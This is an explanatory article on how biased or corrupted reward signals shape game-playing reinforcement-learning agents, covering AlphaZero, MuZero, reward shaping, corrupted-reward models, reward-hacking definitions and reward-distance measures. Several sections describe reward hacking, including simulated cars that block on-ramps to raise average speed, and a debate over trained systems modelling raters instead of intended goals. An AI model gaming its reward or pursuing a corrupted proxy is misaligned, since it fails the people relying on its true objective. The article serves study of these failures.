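# Measuring the effect of biased reward signals on learned game-playing agents

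## How a reward shapes a game-playing agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Games have long been a popular testing ground because they have fixed rules and results that anyone can check, and they are easy to replay a million times. The designer still has to choose what to reward. A chess agent can receive points for winning, but also for capturing pieces, for moves that a stronger engine approves, or for moves that a second network, trained on human judgements, rates highly. If those points are wrong in a consistent direction, the agent learns from the error as readily as it learns from accurate rewards.

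The *true reward* is the quantity the designer wants maximised, such as winning under the rules of the game. The *training reward* is the number the agent receives while it learns. That number comes from the *reward source*, which may be the game result, the score, a hand-written bonus, an engine's evaluation or a learned reward model. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the true reward, such as material captured. A *biased reward* is a training reward that differs from the true reward systematically, in a direction that depends on the position or the move. *Reward noise* consists of random errors that favour no particular position or move. Training on more games tends to average out noise, but it does not average out bias and may only teach the agent that bias more thoroughly.

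### A game small enough to solve by hand

Two players take turns removing counters from a heap of four. A *move* removes one or two counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The *state* is the number of counters left and whose turn it is. The only reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The *return* from a state is the sum of the rewards still to come for the player to move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing moves, such as "always take two", and a *value function* is the agent's estimate of the return from each state.

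With correct play, a position with one or two counters is worth +1 to the player to move, who can finish the game immediately. Three counters are worth −1 because either move lets the opponent finish. Four are worth +1 because the player can take one and leave the opponent with three.

Now suppose the designer thinks that bold moves win games and adds a bonus for every move that takes two counters. Working backwards from the end of the heap gives these values and best moves:

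| Counters left | True reward only | Bonus of 0.5 for taking two | Bonus of 3 for taking two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, take one | +1, take one | +1, take one |
| 2 | +1, take two | +1.5, take two | +4, take two |
| 3 | −1, either move | −0.5, take two | +2, take two |
| 4 | +1, take one | +0.5, take one | −1, take two |

At four counters, the agent still makes the winning move with the small bonus, but the large one makes it take two and lose. The choice flips when the bonus passes 2, the difference in value between a loss and a win. At three counters, both moves lose against correct play, so even the small bonus changes the agent's behaviour by breaking the tie. Against a careless opponent, taking one is better because it leaves two counters and the opponent may make a mistake, which is impossible with the single counter left after taking two.

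Some errors do not change which moves an agent chooses. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, note that a perfect value function with a constant added would look inaccurate but still lead to the best moves. A biased reward is therefore defined as one whose error depends on the position or the move.

### One cycle of AlphaZero

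Nobody can write out such a table for chess, so an agent has to learn an approximation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with no knowledge beyond the rules. AlphaZero uses one neural network, which takes a position *s* and returns a list of move probabilities *p*, called the policy, and a number *v*, which estimates the final result for the player to move. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

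Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulated line at a time. The number of these simulations is the *search budget*: 800 per move in AlphaZero's training. For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the program stores the network's prior probability *P*, a count *N* of how often the search has tried the move, and the mean value *Q* of the positions it has found beyond it. A simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, write that score as

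Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all moves *b* from *s*. *Q* draws the search to moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the expression draws it to moves that the network proposes and the search has seldom tried, and the constant *c* sets the balance.

An error in evaluation can change which move the search explores next. Suppose *c* is 1.25 and two moves each have a prior of 0.4. The search has tried move A 60 times, with a mean value of 0.30, and move B 40 times, with a mean value of 0.10. Their scores are about 0.38 and 0.22, so the next simulation follows A. If an error adds 0.2 to every evaluation of the positions reached through B, B's score rises to about 0.42 and the next simulation follows B instead.

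When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, giving priors for its moves and a value *v*. If the game has ended at that position, the value comes from the rules instead. In a step called the backup, the program carries this value back along the path, switching its sign at each move because one player's gain is the other's loss, and sets each *Q* on the path to the mean of all evaluations beneath it. Once the search budget runs out, the program converts the visit counts at the root into search probabilities π, which give more weight to the moves the search tried most. The program draws its move at random from π in training but plays the most visited move in matches.

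At the end of the game the rules give a result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program stores every position of the game together with its search probabilities and with *z* as seen by the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The logarithmic term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term discourages large weights. The network then plays the next games with its new weights, and the cycle repeats. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 44 million games and 700,000 weight updates in nine hours.

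This loss does not credit moves directly with reward. The reward reaches the policy through the search, which relies on the value function and on the scoring of finished games. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), *policy improvement*, the tendency of the search to recommend better moves than the network alone, holds as long as the value estimates used in the search are accurate enough. With a biased reward, the training cycle can run just as smoothly, but each new network gets better at obtaining something other than wins.

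### Where a biased reward enters

The most obvious place for a bias to enter is the final result, *z*. A designer who replaces win or loss with the margin of victory changes *z* and everything that depends on it. KataGo, a Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), combines the two by adding a score term c·f((x − x₀)/b) to the usual ±1 for the result. Here *x* is the final margin, *x₀* the margin that the network expects at the start of the search, *b* the width of the board, and *f* a curve that flattens out between −1 and 1. The weight *c* was 0.5, later 0.4. At 0.5, any win is still worth more than any loss, but a risky line can be worth more than a certain win. A certain win by exactly the expected margin is worth 1, while a line that wins hugely nine times in ten can approach 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2, even if the tenth game is a crushing defeat. Whether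 the score term is a bias depends on the true reward. It is a bias if only winning counts, but KataGo's developers also wanted a program useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, where the margin matters.

Small decisions about when a game ends can also bias *z*. Silver and colleagues cut off overlong games of chess and shogi and scored them as draws, which undervalues positions that take a long time to win. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, resigned training games when the search value fell below a threshold. If the network wrongly judged a position hopeless, the program could resign and record a loss that confirmed the judgement, unless the designers played some of these games out as a check.

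Bonuses along the way are a further entrance. AlphaZero has none, but its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, applied to 57 Atari video games as well as to board games, has to handle points scored in mid-play. Its value target for a position at time *t* is

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n},

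where each *u* is a reward received, ν is the search's own estimate *n* steps later, and the discount γ shrinks whatever arrives late. A biased bonus enters here twice over. It raises the training target, and it also enters the search, because MuZero learns to predict rewards and adds the predictions up during the backup. The discount can be a bias in its own right. MuZero uses 0.997 per step on Atari, so a point 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of a point now. If the designer cares only about the final score, the training reward favours quick points.

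A designer can also change the evaluation of leaf positions, where simulations stop, without changing the game results. In Othello, Boeckx and Neyt scored each position by a weighted mix of seven rules of thumb, such as corners held and moves available, and added 0.15 times the change in that score to the network's value at each leaf. They still trained the value on the true result, so the addition changed only the search and, through it, the visit counts that the policy learns to copy. With this addition alone, the agent needed slightly more training rounds than plain AlphaZero to win 75 per cent of games against the highest level they used of the Othello engine Edax. Combined with an extra network output that learned to predict the same rules of thumb, the addition sped up learning, though the advantage shrank as the search budget grew. They suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies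 without such guidance.

Two features of AlphaZero's search partly limit the damage from bad leaf values. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging values over a large subtree lets the network's errors cancel, whereas a conventional chess engine would pass the largest error up to the root. This works when the errors have mixed signs, but errors that all have the same sign do not cancel. The search also scores finished games by the rules, which corrects the values of positions close to the end. MuZero lacks this second safeguard because its search uses the network's prediction even where the game is already over.

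The last place a reward can shape the agent is the rule for accepting a new network. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55 per cent of its games against the best previous one before it could generate training games. This rule does not change the loss, but it determines which network supplies the data. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a Go network learns to maximise its score but replaces its predecessor only on the basis of games won, so winning acts as a filter on a biased training reward. A network could also be trained on wins and selected for something else. AlphaZero dropped the test and always plays with its latest weights, so its training loop has no second measurement that might reveal a fault in the reward.

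### Learning without search

Many agents never build a search tree, and a biased reward affects them more directly. Boige and colleagues trained such an agent on Connect Four and on Hex, a connection game, using a 7×7 board for Hex. For each position, the agent looks one move ahead and adds each move's immediate reward to the negated value of the position that follows. The largest sum becomes the training target for its network, so any bias in the immediate reward becomes part of that target. The agent has no separate policy and plays the move with the largest sum, apart from occasional random moves during training. An error in the value of one position passes to the position before it, then to the one before that, whereas AlphaZero trains the value of every position directly on the result of a complete game.

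Learning without search is not necessarily less accurate. Measured against perfect solvers, the values in this experiment were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero agent that Boige and colleagues trained for comparison. But learning without search led to worse play in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, a standard method without search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same, the agent learned more slowly and its final score was much lower. The learning method can evidently change an agent considerably even when the reward stays the same.

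### Three effects and how to tell them apart

A biased reward can make an agent play worse. *Playing strength* is how often an agent wins against a stated set of opponents at a stated search budget. The agent with the bonus of 3 loses strength when it faces four counters and a competent opponent. A bias can also change how an agent plays without changing how often it wins. A Go agent trained on margins might win by twenty points where another wins by half a point, even though both win the same number of games. Two agents may win equally often against one opponent but not against another, as the heap of three counters shows.

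The remaining effect is a *corrupted objective*, a goal other than the true one that the trained agent pursues competently, including in situations unlike its training. The agent with the bonus of 3 makes no mistakes by its own numbers, since at four counters it loses 1 by taking two and would lose 2 by taking one. A lost match cannot reveal a corrupted objective, because an agent that moves at random loses too, and reading the training reward from the code cannot reveal one either. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the states that a learned policy leads an agent to pursue from the metric by which the agent counts a state as valuable. The two can differ, because an agent may train on a biased reward and never learn to seek what the bias favours, or train on the true reward and learn to seek a proxy that happened to accompany it.

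Measuring these effects first requires a way to compare agents that learned from different rewards. Their training scores are in different units, so the comparison needs a common measure, such as match results or the true reward.

The reward's influence also has to be isolated from that of search and training. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and its network alone at 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a modest bias on the network. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out that AlphaZero's search can in principle use policy and value networks trained in any other way, so an experimenter can vary one component and hold the others fixed.

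The hardest question is how to prove that an agent's objective is corrupted. The evidence has to rule out incompetence, and it has to come from cases where the true reward and the suspected proxy favour different moves. A position or level built to create such a case is a *conflict test*. A heap of four counters is one for the agent with the bonus of 3, though a single losing move there could still be a blunder. If the agent keeps accurately giving up wins for the bonus on heaps it never saw in training, blunders become an unlikely explanation.

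## Theory: which reward errors change the best move

An agent chooses a move by comparing it with the alternatives, so an error in the reward harms its play only when it changes the result of a comparison. Suppose a chess agent can choose between a safe line that wins 90 per cent of games and a risky line that wins 60 per cent, with no draws in either. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe line is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the risky one 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

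A faulty program now flips one recorded result in five at random. Each average shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its old value, which leaves 0.48 for the safe line and 0.12 for the risky one. The order stays the same, but the agent needs more games to detect it. With accurate results, the gap between the averages is twice its standard error after about 15 games in each line, compared with about 54 with the faulty program. The gap disappears only if the program flips half of all results.

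A different fault adds 0.7 to the result of every game in the risky line. This raises the line's average to 0.9, above the safe line's 0.8, however many games the agent plays.

Random flips can still change the best move if the agent also receives a reward that the flips don't affect. In the heap game, a bonus for taking two counters led the agent to give up a win once the bonus exceeded 2, the difference in reward between winning and losing. Flipping one result in five reduces that difference to 1.2 on average but leaves the bonus unchanged, so a bonus of 1.5, which is harmless when results are accurate, now leads the agent to give up the win.

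### Noisy labels and biased ratings

Image classifiers can learn from very noisy data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still recognised more than 90 per cent of the test digits. They then skewed the errors so that each digit received some wrong labels more often than others. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, however, a network needed more clean labels as the noise increased, from 2,000 with ten noisy labels for each clean one to 10,000 with fifty.

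Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The proof requires symmetric noise, meaning that every wrong label is equally likely. With two classes the limit is one half, the same as for flipped game results.

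People disagree about whether any of this applies to biased human ratings. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, discusses the MNIST result. Simplicia asks why biased ratings wouldn't likewise just make an AI system perform slightly worse. Doomimir holds that people who rate actions by how good they look will make mistakes, so training favours a system that models the rating process over one that adopts the goal the raters had in mind. The dialogue breaks off before he addresses the experiment itself, but it prompted further arguments on both sides.

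The pessimists point out that Rolnick and colleagues always kept the right label at least as common as any wrong one. When raters consistently prefer a wrong answer, the wrong label is the most common, and the experiment implies that the network will learn it. They add that accuracy stays flat for so long only because the experimenters count just the network's most likely label, while the probability it gives to the wrong label may be rising. The optimists reply that labelling many ones as sevens is already a systematic error, and one simple enough to describe in a sentence. If such errors were as harmful as the pessimists claim, accuracy should have suffered well before the wrong label became as common as the right one.

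Both sides also cite an OpenAI experiment on "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a large language model learns from a smaller one's labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which favours the optimists, but they copied many when the mistakes were easy to predict. As a test in games, one participant in the debate proposed training models of increasing size on a collection of games with exploitable scoring faults, then training them further on a new Atari game with its own fault. If exploiting the fault earns a higher score than playing properly, true performance might fall as the models get stronger, even if the experimenter stops training early. The proposer was unsure whether this would happen in Atari games.

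For game-playing agents the pessimists have the stronger case, for a reason that has little to do with human raters. A classifier reports the most frequent label, whereas a value function trained on squared error learns the average. Suppose wins score +1 and losses −1, the risky line wins 85 per cent of its games, so that it is worth 0.70, and a fault records 40 per cent of its losses as wins. Most losses still carry the right label, so a classifier predicting the result would be unaffected. But the recorded wins rise to 91 per cent, the line's average rises to 0.82, and the agent prefers it to the safe line at 0.80. Rolnick and colleagues also let the errors depend only on the digit, not on the particular image. An agent whose reward errors depend on the position can steer towards the positions where those errors raise its reward most, whereas a classifier does not choose which images it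 sees.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some position-dependent bonuses do not change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies *reward shaping*, which adds bonuses during a task to speed up learning. The paper models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

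The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. In chess this could be the agent's material lead. A step from *s* to *s′* then earns the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In a game of any length, only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the potential of every finished game is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The value of every move from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best move stays the same.

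The proof covers a single agent, but it extends easily to a two-player game in which one side's bonus is the other side's loss. The bonus shifts the total reward of every complete game from a given position by the same constant, so neither player's best move changes.

The cancellation depends on details that a designer can easily get wrong. Suppose a chess program receives 3 points for winning a knight, 1 for winning the game and −1 for losing it. It earns 1 in a line where it wins with equal material, but 3 − 1 = 2 in a line where it takes a knight and gets mated. With a proper potential, the material lead is set to zero when the game ends, so the program loses the 3 points and the second line is worth the correct −1.

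Leaving out γ is a subtler mistake. If the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the agent discounts its rewards, each step adds an error of (1 − γ) times the new potential. At MuZero's discount of 0.997, just holding a three-pawn lead for 100 steps would add 3 × (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰), or about 0.78 points, which is most of the value of a win.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe in every Markov decision process. Any other bonus produces a worse policy in at least some of them, and Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to such bonuses. These bonuses can still be harmless in a particular game. The heap game's bonus of 0.5 is not potential-based, yet the agent still makes the winning move from four counters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends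 the analysis to all transformations that preserve the best policies of a given task.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect throughout training as starting the agent's estimate of each move's value at the potential of the current state. Good training eventually removes the effect of these starting estimates. But if an experimenter stops before learning is complete, a shaped agent and an unshaped one may play differently, even though the theorem holds for both.

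Search usually stops before the game ends, so the potential of the leaf position remains in the sum. It cancels if the value network has learned the shaped return, which already has that potential subtracted. In Boeckx and Neyt's Othello agent, the network learned true results, so the leaf's potential does not cancel and the search is biased towards positions that score well on the rules of thumb.

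### When the agent cannot trust its reward

Shaping is a known addition with a known form. Often the designer does not know where the reward is wrong, and neither does the agent. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, the tuple

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, Ṙ, C⟩.

*S*, *A* and 𝓡 are the sets of states, actions and possible rewards, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. *T* gives the transition probabilities and Ṙ(*s*) the true reward in each state. The model adds a corruption function *C*, which turns the true reward in a state into the observed one, R̂(*s*) = C(*s*, Ṙ(*s*)). If a bug in a chess engine gives every blocked position a reward of 1, *C* maps any true reward to 1 in blocked positions and leaves rewards in all other positions unchanged. The agent learns only from R̂, but its *regret*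 is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about the task.

If there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, no agent is guaranteed to learn a good policy. Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world, where the true reward is Ṙ, with a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ and the corruption function produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one whatever reward it gains in the other.

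Suppose two moves have observed rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and these figures are either accurate or exactly reversed. An agent that always picks the first move has a regret of 0 if the figures are accurate and 0.6 if they are reversed. An agent that chooses between the moves with equal probability has an average reward of 0.5 and an expected regret of 0.3 in both cases. No policy has a lower worst-case expected regret, because the expected regrets in the two cases always sum to 0.6.

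Real faults are rarely so general, and Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. Even under these assumptions, they construct a set of worlds in which an agent that maximises its observed reward does almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, only two of them corrupt, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. This happens when the corrupt states are the worst one, which looks best, and the best one, which looks poor. An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one does no better, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

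In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reward against. If it can also learn about that reward from other states, it can recover the true value when at least one of the observing states is known to be uncorrupted, or when more than 2*q* states provide observations and at most *q* of them are corrupt. With two corrupt states, five observations are enough because the three uncorrupted ones agree and form a majority. The rules of a board game provide an unusually good second source of information. A designer who distrusts an engine's evaluation can play the position out many times and count the wins, although the count also depends on how well both sides play.

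Without a second source, the agent can limit the damage by optimising less. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, rather than taking the one with the highest. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Ordinary forms of randomness, such as an occasional random move, have no comparable guarantee. Chess fits the assumptions badly because many positions have a single good move, and choosing at random from a wider set would lose games even with a perfect reward.

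### Hackable proxies

The corrupt-reward model does not determine which proxies are safe to maximise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This definition is extremely strict and covers every possible improvement, including small ones made partway through training.

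Tournament scoring shows how strict the condition for an unhackable proxy is. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the proxy is the football system of 3, 1 and 0. Both rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and under both the best policy is to win every game. An agent that always draws averages 0.5 in true reward and 1 in football points, while one that wins 40 per cent of its games and loses the rest averages 0.4 and 1.2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so football scoring is hackable.

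The same argument works almost everywhere because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and makes each move there. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function has one direction in which expected return rises fastest. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true reward coincide, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues find that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose moves at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises the result as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling.

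A definition that rules out nearly every proxy is of limited help in choosing one, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition. They start from a *base policy*, such as the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward. A proxy is *correlated* if its correlation *r* with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy produces. A correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Football scoring is not hackable if the agent can win every game, but it would be if the base policy were to accept a draw and the agent's only other option were the gamble above.

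This version also gives designers a property they can prove. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It proves that maximising the repaired proxies covered by its main theorem cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy. Doing no worse than the starting policy is a weak guarantee for a chess program, which usually starts training with random moves.

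### The distance between two reward functions

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, but an experimenter comparing several biased rewards needs a numerical measure. Comparing the rewards entry by entry is misleading because shaping can change every entry without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a distance called EPIC that avoids this problem and requires no training.

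EPIC first converts each reward function *R* into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here *E* is an average over *S*, *A* and *S′*, which are states and actions drawn at random. The correction adds the average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average for leaving the old one, and removes an overall constant. This cancels any potential. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps. It ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones.

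In a long game on two squares, X and Y, without discounting, the agent earns a point each time it steps from X to Y, so its best plan is to move back and forth. One alternative reward adds shaping with a potential of 0 on X and −2 on Y. Another adds a bonus of 1 for waiting on Y.

| | True reward | With shaping | With waiting bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | −1 | 1 |
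| Y to X | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay on Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best plan | shuttle | shuttle | wait on Y |
| Plain correlation with true reward | 1 | −0.66 | 0.58 |
| EPIC distance from true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Under the true reward, the average for leaving X is 0.5, the average for leaving Y is 0 and the overall average is 0.25, so the standard form of the step from X to Y is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Under the shaped reward it is −1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.25, also 0.25, and the other three steps match. Under the waiting bonus it is 0.5, and across all four steps the standard forms of the waiting bonus and the true reward have zero correlation. Judged by plain correlation, the waiting bonus would have been the better proxy, although it makes the agent collect one true point and then stand still.

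EPIC draws steps at random, including ones the game does not allow. In chess, most pairs of positions are not connected by a legal move, so much of the average would come from steps that no agent can take. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that use the actual transitions. One version takes the expected reward for each move, adds the discounted value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, with both values computed for some fixed policy. It does this for both reward functions, scales the results to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

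For example, the two chess lines from the beginning have true values of 0.8 and 0.2. If the fixed policy picks either line equally often, the current position is worth 0.5 and the differences are 0.3 and −0.3. Scaled to length 1, they become 0.71 and −0.71. Random flips change the values to 0.48 and 0.12 and the differences to 0.18 and −0.18, but the scaled figures are still 0.71 and −0.71, so the distance is 0. The bonus of 0.7 for the risky line gives values of 0.8 and 0.9 and scaled figures of −0.71 and 0.71, at a distance of 2, the largest possible. With only two moves, the distance is always 0 or 2, because a reward either keeps their order or reverses it.

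Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that these distances bound the worst-case regret from above and below. A policy that gains much on one reward while losing much on the other exists if the distance is large, but not if it is small. The bounds don't show whether a particular agent, with its own network and search budget, will find such a policy. Computing either distance also requires the true reward, which is available from the rules in a board game but unavailable to the designer in many other tasks.

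### Why a small average error is not enough

Designers usually check a learned reward model by its average error on a set of test positions. A limit on the largest error would be much more useful, because if no evaluation is off by more than 0.3, the error cannot reverse the ranking of two moves whose true values differ by more than 0.6. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming such a limit but decided against it, because every example of corrupt reward that motivated their work would violate it.

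A small average error gives far weaker protection. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a thousand test positions by 1, all of the same kind, and is right about the rest. Its average error is only 0.001, but an agent that can steer the game into such positions will encounter the full error in every game, which is enough to make it prefer the risky line. To rule this out, the designer would need an average error below 0.0006, or below 0.00006 if the positions were ten times rarer.

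Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For given test data, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees a small regret. But for any fixed average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still permit a policy with a large regret. They find that the problem persists under common methods of keeping the trained policy close to its starting point.

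Even random errors can cause this problem once a reward model has stored them, because the same error then recurs each time the position comes up. If an agent chooses among 100 equally good moves whose evaluations carry independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will pick the move with the largest positive error, which overrates that move by about 0.25 on average. This effect grows as the search widens.

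How far the agent strays from the tested positions is therefore as important as the size of the error. Laidlaw and colleagues put both into one inequality. Write J(π, R) for the return of policy π under the true reward *R* and J(π, R̃) for its return under the proxy R̃. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

[J(π, R) − J(base, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · ([J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

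The left side is the gain in true reward. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty, which grows as the correlation *r* weakens and as χ² increases. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose an agent spends all its time in situations that made up a fifth of the base policy's play, and divides its time among them in the same proportions as the base policy did. Then χ² is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4. If those situations made up a tenth of the base policy's play, χ² would be 9, and if they made up a hundredth, it would be 99.

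If the correlation is 0.9 and the agent raises its proxy reward by one standard deviation, a χ² of 4 gives a penalty of 0.87, and the true reward must rise by at least 0.14 standard deviations. A χ² of 9 gives a penalty of 1.31, which exceeds the proxy gain, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. With a χ² of 99, the agent would need a proxy gain of more than 4.3 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. An agent that learns chess from random play soon reaches positions that random play almost never produces, so the inequality guarantees practically nothing for it.

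A penalty for departing from an earlier policy can instead compare the two policies move by move, as developers of language models commonly do. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in general almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement, since a slight change in each choice can lead to very different situations later. An agent that changes one move in a hundred at random will change at least one move in 63 per cent of its 100-move games, and in chess a single changed move can lead to a very different position.

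In their experiments, the correlation broke down much as the theory predicts. One task was a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two were clearly correlated under ordinary driving, but cars trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the main road fast and left everyone behind them waiting. The median true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Maximising the proxy also earned less true reward than the base policy in four other tasks.

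Adding a penalty based on χ² raised the traffic result to −1,150, not far from the −930 of cars trained on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues reported the best of several penalty strengths, and picking it required the true reward.

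## Matches: comparing agents trained on different rewards

The theoretical bounds concern the worst policy that a biased reward permits, but an experimenter usually wants to know how many more games an agent loses because of a particular bias. To measure this directly, one can train one agent on the true reward and another on the biased one, then have them play each other. The result reflects the reward only if nothing else differed in training and there are enough games and training runs to rule out luck.

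### Training the two agents alike

Both agents need the same network architecture, amount of training and search budget. Repeating the match at several search budgets helps later to separate the effect of the reward from that of the search. An AlphaZero-type program has many other settings. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for AlphaZero-like Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied twelve of them in a small program for 6×6 Othello, including the learning rate, the number of games per training cycle and the share of games a new network must win to replace the old one. Training was very sensitive to these choices, and more training sometimes made the agent worse. Each setting had only one run, so part of the variation may be luck, but a mismatch in any of them could easily be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

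"The same amount of training" is ambiguous because a reward can change how long games last. If a bonus for captures leads to games of 120 moves for one agent while the other agent's games last 80, the first agent gets 50% more data from the same number of games. For this reason, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends a fixed number of steps. It also notes that shortening the training on Atari games dramatically changes which methods perform best, so it is worth comparing the agents at more than one stage of training.

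Both agents need the same rule for accepting new networks, because a test match brings the true reward back into training. They also need the same rule for choosing which network plays the final match. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined CURL, a method that had apparently beaten the older DER on Atari games. CURL's published scores were the maximum over several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. Scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published figures.

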